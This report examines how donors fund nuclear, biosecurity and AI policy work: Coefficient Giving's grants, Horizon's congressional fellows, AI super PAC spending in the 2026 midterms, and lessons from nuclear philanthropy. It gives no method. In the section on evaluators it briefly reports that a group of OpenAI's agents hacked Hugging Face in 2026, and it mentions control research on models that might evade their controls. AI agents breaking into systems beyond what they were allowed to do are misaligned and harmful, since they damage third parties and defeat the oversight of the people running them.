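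In March 2026, after the United States went to war with Iran, Quincy suggested that money from contractors and foreign governments might explain why so many think tanks had supported the war. Its data cannot be used to test this, because the three supporters of the war that it criticises for secrecy disclose no donors. Two of them, the American Enterprise Institute and the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, have policies against taking money from foreign governments. An earlier Quincy report says that none of the tracker's data implies causation.

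A foundation's departure can make the other funders more influential even if they give no more money. Suppose a think tank with a $2 million budget gets $800,000 from a foundation, $800,000 from governments and $400,000 from contractors. If the foundation leaves and nobody replaces it, the contractors' share rises from 20 to 33 percent and the governments' from 40 to 67 percent. A threat by either group to withdraw would then be much more serious. The choice of experts may change too, because a critic of deterrence has few other places to apply, while a specialist in missile defence can find work with a contractor.

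No one has shown that this happened after MacArthur left. Contractors gave about $7 million in 2024, no more than their earlier average, even though Quincy was counting more think tanks by then. If their influence on nuclear policy has grown, it is probably because foundations are giving less.

### Which safeguards work?

Disclosure is the most common proposal, and Quincy wants Congress to require it for any corporate or government gift above $10,000. Most think tanks that disclose anything publish one list of donors for the whole institution, so a reader cannot tell who paid for a particular report. Listing donors by project would be more useful. Witnesses before House committees are supposed to declare conflicts of interest related to the hearing, and one from the Hudson Institute named three contractors when he testified on a drone programme. But many witnesses ignore the rule, and the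 Senate has no such requirement. Between 2021 and 2024, 34 percent of think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from institutions that name no donors.

An annual survey by the consultancy On Think Tanks found that 35 percent of North American think tanks disclose their funding sources, compared with 67 percent in Asia, according to Responsible Statecraft. Foundation money is easier to trace because private foundations must list their grants in their tax returns, and many also describe each grant's purpose online. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it does not stop analysts from worrying about their next grant.

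An organisation with several funders can cope more easily with losing one. On Think Tanks analysed 297 responses from 95 countries and found that a fifth of think tanks depended on one donor for at least 80 percent of their money. But several funders offer little protection if they all want the same thing or copy each other. Michael Hartmann, who spent almost twenty years on the staff of the conservative Bradley Foundation, told the Quincy panel that the foundation asked applicants who else supported them. Staff used the answers partly for "comfort", because another foundation's grant made theirs seem safer. Members of the nuclear consortium go further and assess the same proposals together, so an idea they all dislike loses several possible funders at once.

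General support grants let a think tank choose its own subjects. Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks argues that the form of funding affects independence more than its source does. This is plausible for the choice of topics, but less so for self-censorship, because a general grant also has to be renewed. One grant manager told Egeland and Pelopidas that a "very disloyal" recipient knew it might get nothing next time. A long grant would probably reduce self-censorship more than an unrestricted one-year grant.

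Some institutions refuse money from interested parties. RAND takes none from firms that mainly supply the Pentagon, although the US government gave it more than $1.4 billion between 2019 and 2023. The Heritage Foundation says it no longer accepts money from the defence industry, but outsiders cannot check this because it publishes no list of corporate donors. Pelopidas's own programme turns down weapons makers, the defence ministries of nuclear-armed states and disarmament campaigners. It can do this because the European Research Council funds it, and few think tanks have a similar source of funding. Cornell's peace studies institute decided against seeking Koch money. A Harvard colleague whose centre had accepted Koch funding argued that the money would otherwise go to less competent or less scrupulous scholars.

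A contract can also guarantee the right to publish, so that the funder may comment on a draft but cannot block it. This is roughly what happened with the Atlantic Council's report on Iran. Such a clause would have helped the analyst whose project was cancelled only if it also required the funder to keep paying until the work was finished, and it cannot help with reports that nobody dares to propose.

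No one seems to have properly tested these safeguards in nuclear policy. The evidence for them comes from surveys, interviews and individual cases, and no one has compared the published work of think tanks that use a safeguard with that of similar think tanks that don't.

Researchers could use MacArthur's departure to test whether funding affects what experts say. They could take think tanks that relied heavily on MacArthur and others that barely did, and collect what each published on nuclear weapons before 2021 and after 2023. Readers who were not told the authors or funders could score how critical each report was of deterrence and new weapons programmes. If the think tanks that lost the most MacArthur money became less critical than the others, or stopped covering the subject, that would be much better evidence of influence than any donor list. Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed many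 experts' minds in the same years, but it affected both groups, so the comparison would still be useful.

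## How donors fund AI and biosecurity policy

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began funding work on biological weapons in 2000, when the US government was not organised to deal with them. In 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to senators and news organisations, and five people died. According to the foundation, its biosecurity programme spent $44.1 million before closing in 2010.

### What Sloan's money bought

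Sloan started by funding preparedness. It helped pay for Ready.gov, the Department of Homeland Security's emergency preparedness website, and for a similar campaign in New York. It funded an Interpol programme that trained police around the world to prevent bioterrorism. It also supported the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

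Other grants dealt with legitimate research that somebody might misuse. Sloan helped fund a National Academies study, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the geneticist who chaired it. Sloan also paid for a World Health Organization programme that produced official guidance on responsible research.

Governments adopted some of this work. Homeland Security still runs Ready.gov. The Fink report recommended a national advisory board on research that could be misused, and the US government created one in 2004. It is more plausible that this work made a difference to the board than to the website, because a department founded to deal with terrorism would probably have made a website anyway.

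The Sloan Foundation says its programme drew so much attention to biological threats that federal biodefence funding rose by more than 2,000 percent between 2000 and 2010. The anthrax letters explain that increase much better than Sloan's grants of $4.4 million a year. But because Sloan started earlier, some specialists were already at work when the federal money arrived.

The Pittsburgh centre survived Sloan's departure, and the foundation's knowledge passed to a later funder. *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski* (Berger and Rosenberg, 2013) records what Sloan's programme director told the charity evaluator GiveWell about the field. GiveWell's research on such causes became Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and Berger later became its chief executive. Open Philanthropy started making biosecurity grants roughly five years after Sloan closed its programme and about five years before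 COVID-19.

Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. Three of them, for example, were general support grants to two groups that develop or promote policy. Open Philanthropy gave $2.97 million in two grants to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which holds public meetings, publishes reports and presses the government to change its biodefence policy. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio* reports the third grant, $4 million over three years to a group that develops both technology and policy proposals.

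### Who pays for AI work

Coefficient Giving is also the largest known donor to work on catastrophic risks from AI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. (Those three figures add up to almost all of the $260 million on its biosecurity page, so that page probably leaves out the newest grants.)

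Most of the largest AI grants it describes are for technical research. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that might misbehave. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress that officials can use, will receive $68 million over three years.

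Coefficient Giving does not say how much of the total is meant to change government decisions. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covers policy, law and international coordination, and typical grants are $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Even a hundred such policy grants might cost less than Resolution. Coefficient Giving has also hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

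The collapse of FTX left Longview Philanthropy with little money for nuclear grants. Longview now runs two funds that pay for AI work. One is a private fund that supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, some of them for advocacy (Longview Philanthropy, *Frontier AI Fund*). Longview offers the fund's first grant report to potential donors of more than $100,000. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on the field, puts the grants at $11.1 million. According to the same source, Longview gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, so adding the two donors' totals may count some money twice. Longview's other fund is open to anyone and took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each (Longview Philanthropy, 2025, *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*).

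A group of older foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mellon, announced Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation said that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors would manage the group's pooled fund, and that MacArthur would also start a new Big Bet on AI, a time-limited programme like the one it had ended in nuclear policy. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the pooled fund's first awards, and Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title counts 12 grantees. The AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two advocacy and research groups, received $500,000 each, as did the Council on Foreign Relations. Other grants went to journalism, education and a technology group that works on public memory. Most of this work concerns AI's effects on jobs, rights and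 democracy, so only a small part of Humanity AI's money bears on catastrophic risk.

Two smaller pooled funds also publish recent figures. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* reports more than €4.7 million from 17 funders. More than half of the groups the fund supports work on social or environmental justice. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports more than $1 million in grants.

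| Donor | Amount | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | $351 million | 2025 | Commitments, including grants that last several years |
| Coefficient Giving, AI | over $1 billion | 2026 (forecast) | The same |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $65 million | 2025 | All biosecurity grants |
| Humanity AI | over $18 million | May 2026 | Pooled grants, with $10 million reserved for an open call |
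| Longview, private AI fund | $11.1 million | First nine months | Grants to 18 organisations |
| Longview, public fund | $1.5 million | 2025 | Donations received, for AI and other emerging risks |
| European AI & Society Fund | over €4.7 million | 2025 | Money received from funders |
| Founders Pledge | over $1 million | First half of 2026 | Grants on the risks of advanced AI |

The table's figures measure different things, but the gap between Coefficient Giving and the other funders is too large to be due to differences in definition. If Coefficient Giving cut its AI budget by a tenth, the other funds in the table could not replace the money.

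That may change if people made rich by AI companies start giving on a large scale. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Longterm Wiki estimated that, at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, between $27 billion and $76 billion could reach causes favoured by effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar and have long worried about AI. The estimate comes from a rough model, and most of the pledges behind it have not yet come due. Still, even the low estimate, spread over twenty years, would be $1.35 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants in 2026. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly so that grantees will be ready to use such money, though it does not know how much will come or when.

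### Fellows in and near government

Congress has few AI specialists. In October 2026, Irwin reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...* that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Committees have some technical staff, but a member's aide usually handles AI along with several other subjects. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has introduced a bill requiring AI companies to report security breaches, was about to directly recruit the first fellow to work only on AI.

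The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays specialists to work full-time in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for one or two years, at no cost to the host. Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works, then talk to potential hosts and start work if they and a host choose each other. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that higher pay would attract people who would not stay for a government salary. Horizon has since taken applications for fellows who will start full-time work in 2027.

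Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, a good result for a programme meant to start careers. But the fellows applied because they wanted such a career, and some would have entered government without Horizon.

The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, runs a cheaper programme whose fellows keep their jobs and spend six months, part-time, turning an idea into a proposal that a government could adopt. Each fellow gets a $5,000 stipend, an editor, a mentor and training in how to approach officials. According to the Federation's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026), 3,700 people applied for the latest round, whose subjects include how the government should evaluate AI models before using them. One Horizon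 fellow's annual salary would cover about twenty of these stipends. However, the Federation's fellows aren't in the office when staff are drafting a bill, as a Horizon fellow is, so they have to persuade somebody to read their memo.

### The dispute over donor-funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, most of them through Horizon. Each of the three senators preparing AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the defence, state and homeland security departments and on two committees that were helping to write AI rules.

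In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) summarised these findings and called the influence covert. The arrangement was legal, and Lazzaro traced it to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to pay for people who work in government.

Politico established who paid the fellows and where they were placed. It did not identify a clause in a bill that a fellow wrote on a donor's behalf, or a rule that an office dropped because of a fellow. The critics in its reporting feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative dangers and away from immediate rules, such as ones on discrimination or privacy, that would cost technology companies money. The placements could not show this, and Blumenthal's licensing plan would, if anything, have burdened the leading companies.

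Zwetsloot replied the following month in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had started the programme and put almost $3 million into its first class of fellows, but Zwetsloot said it let him run the project independently. He said Horizon took no positions on policy, left hosts and fellows to decide what the fellows worked on, and would refuse money from any donor who appeared to want a particular policy outcome. Asked about fellows from large AI companies, he said that having worked for one did not make someone a supporter of it, and that some former employees were quite critical.

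These rules are sensible, but the programme may still attract applicants who already share a donor's worries. Horizon says it does not screen for ideology, but it has not published the figures on accepted and rejected applicants that outsiders would need to check this.

Horizon also said that it would need many funders. It has found some, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but the most important is still Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

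By late 2025 the criticism came mainly from the right, and the objections had changed. The Washington Examiner complained that fellows had worked on export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. One fellow had supported the controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to write it. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final law.

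The 2023 complaint was that donors were protecting the technology industry from regulation, while the 2025 complaint was that they were promoting rules that cost Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, some of its sales. The two are hard to reconcile, though both could be true of different fellows. A simpler explanation is that the fellows worked on whatever their hosts cared about, and critics noticed the cases they disliked. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and a source close to the institute said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

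Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, makes a narrower objection that does not depend on proving influence. He says people whose salaries come from a funder with an interest in a law should not work on that law. Other congressional fellowships, including the ones MacArthur funded on nuclear weapons, have the same problem. Congress could solve it by paying for the specialists itself. Zwetsloot agrees that government needs this expertise in-house and permanently.

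The argument has since widened to the whole movement. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused effective altruists of running a campaign to frighten the public. Roytburg (2025) quotes one defender who laughed at the charge that the movement was a cult, saying its members were saving 50,000 lives a year. Donors' attempts to win over conservatives have also drawn suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* covers Humans First, a campaign that persuaded more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, to ask the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The article quotes a critique claiming that the AI safety movement hires Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". But hiring them does not show that Bannon and the others were insincere, since a group that wants a Republican president to act has an obvious reason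 to hire people he might listen to.

### RAND and the export rules

Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, Politico reported that December. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, made the best-known claim that donor-funded research had shaped an AI rule. He told staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. That month the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chip sales to China, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI.

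Matheny's statement is somewhat more credible than a line in an annual report because he was speaking privately to people who could have contradicted him. But "informed" could describe a minor contribution, and the 2023 rule closed gaps in the broad chip controls that officials had first imposed a year earlier. A RAND memo containing a technical threshold that later appeared in the rule would be much better evidence.

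Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which Matheny founded and where Zwetsloot worked before starting Horizon. Matheny sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board, and RAND has hosted Horizon fellows. An official could therefore read a RAND study, call a Georgetown expert and discuss it with a Horizon fellow without realising that one couple's money had supported all three. The three might still have disagreed, but their advice would have been less independent than it seemed.

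The results depended on who was president. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### Evaluators and government institutes

Officials who want to know what an AI model can do need somebody to test it, and many of the specialists work for nonprofits such as Redwood Research. In 2025, Redwood researchers worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to publish a sketch of how a developer could argue that a model could not evade its controls. In 2026, after a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation. Redwood's donors pay for a skill that governments can use, and officials can check a test more easily than a policy argument.

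Some of the money for such tests comes from the companies whose models need testing. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that began in late 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did several foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which the four companies founded, now announces the grants itself, so the fund is somewhat less independent of the companies.

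### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to make the government an intermediary between the companies and the researchers. Its Alignment Project funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, with money from public bodies, companies and philanthropists. The project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners later raised the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

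| Type of funder | Members |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | The UK institute, two British research agencies, and public bodies from Canada and Australia |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services |
| Philanthropic and private funds | Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Sympatico Ventures |

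The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty won grants of £50,000 to £1 million. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems safe.

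A researcher in this programme can take company money without having to please a particular company. The institute is more exposed to company pressure, because it tests OpenAI's models and OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the programme's £27 million, about a fifth. It also relies on the companies for early access to their models, which is probably worth more to it than the money. The institute has named the funders but has published a separate amount only for OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the total came from companies.

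The programme may not last. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Private donors can outspend the government on the same subject. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously the UK institute's chief scientist. The money may improve the research, but the government has lost one of the people it would need to judge that research.

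### Money in the 2026 elections

None of the foundations may spend money on elections, because US tax law bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates. Individuals and companies can give to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms.

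Two rival networks supplied the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and large gifts from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has received substantial support from Anthropic.

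The networks fought hardest over the Manhattan congressional primary of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's main AI safety law. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal election records to put their spending for and against him at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. The $21.3 million is more than Humanity AI's pooled fund announced for its entire first round. Stan gives slightly higher figures, about $15 million for Bores and over $8.1 million against. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

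The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the winner agreed with him on the main point. Public First outspent its rival by almost two to one and lost. Neither network can take much encouragement from this. One race cannot show whether the money changed votes, and voters had other reasons to choose between the two men.

After June the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and linked this to public anger about data centres and job losses. Leading the Future still spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans supported by either network lost, in an election that went badly for Republicans generally. On the same day voters rejected data centres in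 40 of 41 ballot measures, which suggests that they had formed views on AI independently of the networks' spending.

### When donors own shares in AI companies

Brockman and Andreessen are open about their financial interest in AI rules. A conflict of interest is harder to see when a donor funds a think tank or a fellowship and also owns part of a company that the funded work might affect. Suppose a donor holds $500 million in shares of an AI company and gives $5 million to a group that advises Congress. If the group's advice leads to a rule that raises the share price by 2 percent, the donor gains $10 million, twice the amount of the gift.

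It is not always obvious which rules would benefit a donor who owns shares in an AI company. Light regulation saves the company money, but expensive safety tests might still help a large developer if smaller rivals cannot afford them, and controls on chip sales handicap its Chinese competitors. Critics can therefore accuse the donor of self-interest whatever the grantee recommends. The accusation is more convincing when the grantee supports a rule that suits the donor's company and opposes similar rules that do not.

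Both Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The money was a grant to what was then a nonprofit, and it came with a board seat but no shares.

Donors have tried several ways of limiting the conflict. The most direct is to give the shares away, as Moskovitz reportedly did in 2025 when he moved a large part of his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. He can no longer profit personally from those shares, but the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. A pledge to donate later, like the one Anthropic's founders made, limits the conflict less because the donor still owns the shares in the meantime. Someone who gives away 80 percent also keeps 20 percent of any gain.

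Companies can restrict how a recipient uses their money. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million. The condition keeps the company's money out of campaigns, but if the gift covers the nonprofit's other costs, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

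Recipients can also set rules, as Horizon did when it promised to refuse donors who want particular policies. The promise depends on Horizon's judgement of a donor's motives, and a donor with a financial interest is unlikely to disclose that interest. A published list of donors who hold large stakes in AI companies would let readers judge donors' motives for themselves.

The problem will grow if Anthropic's founders and employees become major donors. Nonprofits that test Anthropic's models, or advise governments on regulating the company, could then depend on people whose wealth rises with its share price. A charity that receives Anthropic shares could sell them at once and invest the money elsewhere. It would miss any later increase in their value, but would no longer have a financial stake in the company.

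## Which lessons from nuclear funding apply to AI

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, studied nuclear philanthropy before it began funding AI policy. In 2013, its predecessor commissioned Soskis's history of the Nunn-Lugar law, two years before the earliest grant on Coefficient Giving's list of AI governance grants. Soskis gave no advice about AI, but he suggested finding out which kind of foundation support had mattered most by interviewing the aides who drafted the law and adding up what Carnegie and MacArthur spent on the field in the 1980s and 1990s. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also commissioned a case study by Paul Rubinson on philanthropy and nuclear nonproliferation.

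Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written soon after the 2020 US election, opens with the story of Nunn-Lugar. It quotes Nunn's recollection that Ashton Carter's report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. A footnote clarifies that the law is only an example of a policy that greatly reduced a catastrophic risk from technology, and that citing it does not imply AI resembles loose warheads. Open Philanthropy's practical lesson was to accept many failed grants for the chance of one such success.

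In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for young fields that resembled AI safety as it was in 2016. His cases included bioethics and free-market economics, but none involved nuclear issues. He found that donors who pay for the obvious things, such as fellowships, conferences and university centres, often succeed in building a field. Bioethics donors spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and the people they supported took over medical ethics from doctors.

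In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) used nuclear history to argue that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control for military AI. This claim is close to Adler's account of the ABM Treaty. Cameron's objection that experts can supply a policy but politicians decide when they want one applies to both.

The literature has grown quickly since then. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four categories: early attempts to control the bomb, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these categories is about the donors who paid for outside work.

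Papers from 2026 come closer to giving donors usable advice. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want AI researchers to develop the tools that arms control diplomats lack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, recommends regular exchanges between officials, AI developers and outside experts. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, suggests that willing states and campaigners negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the main military powers, as they did with cluster munitions. That method would work less well for the most capable AI models, because most of the companies that build them are American or Chinese.

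These works and the nuclear record suggest five lessons for donors, all of which depend to some extent on who owns the technology and whether anyone can measure it.

### Who owns AI, and how to measure it

Governments own nuclear weapons, so a nuclear grantee who persuades the right officials may not need to persuade anyone else. A president can order the Air Force to take missiles off alert, but can change what an AI company does only through a law, a contract, an export rule or the company's agreement. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting complained that comparisons with the Manhattan Project hide this difference, because the US government is not the main builder of AI systems.

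Because private companies own AI systems, donors can try to persuade them as well as the government, and a company can change its safety policy without waiting for Congress. The closest nuclear precedent is the code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear power plants, which the Carnegie Endowment negotiated with funding from Hewlett. But the reactor companies were agreeing to common principles for an established product, while AI companies are racing to release new products.

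Nuclear lessons about measurement are harder to apply to AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly enough that someone might make a bomb. Inspectors can therefore check a country's stocks against a fixed amount. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in an essay printed with the Federation of American Scientists' summary, argues that a similar threshold for computing power is much harder to set. A model's danger also depends on its data, design and training. As training methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given ability, whereas the physics of a bomb stays the same.

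Chips are easier to track than Panda's argument might suggest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each item of nuclear equipment that supplier countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some authors Hatz reviewed think inspectors could verify an AI treaty if it concentrated on chips. Others note that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect, and that a thief could copy a finished model but not a warhead.

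A donor can pay for work on counting chips, but a chip count shows who could train a large model, not what the model can do. This limit matters for grants that resemble the 1986 seismic project, which Carnegie, MacArthur and the W. Alton Jones Foundation supported, according to an account that Soskis quotes. American and Soviet seismologists could read the same record of an explosion. Fujimoto and Benz also cite inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty, who used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that researchers cannot yet examine an AI model and produce safety evidence that all experts would accept. A private demonstration can still settle a narrow question, such as whether a model can break into a particular kind of network.

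### Preparing proposals before a policy window

Donors who pay for detailed proposals in advance assume that politicians in a hurry will use what is ready. In November 1991, Carter's team had a finished study when two senators needed one. Muehlhauser found the same pattern in economics and bioethics. Free-market economists had developed their ideas for decades before the economic crises of the 1970s discredited the alternatives, and bioethicists were already established experts when courts and government commissions needed advice.

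AI policy windows open, but they may be harder to recognise than nuclear ones. Hatz describes how leaders seriously discussed international control of atomic energy between 1944 and 1951, after the bomb had made extreme proposals seem reasonable. Panda warns that AI may have no "Hiroshima moment" and may instead spread gradually, like electricity. If so, donors should expect several small windows, after an accident or during work on a spending bill, and not hold back all their money for a single crisis.

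AI proposals also go out of date faster than those of Carter's team, because Soviet warheads were not improving every few months. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. That is a reason to start early, but a rule written around this year's models may be useless next year.

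A well-designed proposal can separate the parts that will last from those that will need updating. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that governments first define thresholds at which automated AI research would pose severe risks, then decide how to make companies respond if a model crosses one. Specialists could revise the thresholds while the legal powers stayed the same. A donor who pays for such a proposal should therefore also pay someone to keep it current. No one had to do this for a study of Soviet command systems, because Congress used it within weeks.

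A prepared proposal is useful only if it would do some good. Few people in 1991 thought that securing Soviet warheads would make the world more dangerous, but Open Philanthropy was unsure whether tighter American and European regulation of AI would reduce the risk or push development to countries with lower safety standards. The possibility of harm can greatly lower a grant's expected value. In Open Philanthropy's own example, a $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit has an expected value of 40 units. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20.

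This lesson applies to AI, then, but donors need to spend more on checking that a proposal would help and on updating it.

### Supporting people for a decade or more

The case for long-term support depends on experts taking years to train and on their knowledge still being useful when they reach senior posts. Ford's grants to Harvard in the 1970s built the centre that produced Carter's study almost twenty years later.

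Some AI donors doubt that they have twenty years. *We Need Unhobbled Donors*, a post written before the 2026 midterm elections, argues that a dollar spent in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because political opportunities are disappearing. The post is an appeal for money, so its urgency is unsurprising, but anyone who expects the most important decisions within five years should agree, because a student who starts a fellowship now would still be a junior official in 2031.

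What a fellow learns about a particular AI model may be useless within a year, but knowing how an agency writes a rule or how to design a fair test should stay useful for a whole career. A long fellowship is a better investment if it teaches those lasting skills.

The other difficulty is that many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. Foundations never had to compete with such employers for the nuclear strategists of the 1970s. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting said that policymakers did not know the models well enough to write precise rules, and that developers did not know how nuclear commanders make decisions. Paying experienced engineers to spend a year or two in government would address this sooner than training students, though the engineers would need to publicly disclose any shares they keep in their old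 companies.

Donors can also train people who already hold power. Muehlhauser describes how the law professor Henry Manne raised money for short economics courses for judges. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. Attendance does not show that the courses changed how judges ruled, but a student fellowship could not have reached so many officials so quickly.

Decade-long support is still worth some of the money, in case AI progress is slower or the argument over regulation is long. But copying the proportions of the 1970s would be a mistake, because the Ford Foundation could assume then that the nuclear standoff would continue for a generation.

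### Building trust in both parties

Nunn, a Democrat, and Lugar, a Republican, had been meeting Carter and William Perry at foundation-funded events for years before the 1991 briefing. A former Harvard staff member, quoted by Soskis, said that without "established prior relationships" the experts' ideas and the senators' political skill might never have come together. This lesson rests on the assumptions that legislators listen to people they already trust and that a policy lasts longer if both parties support it.

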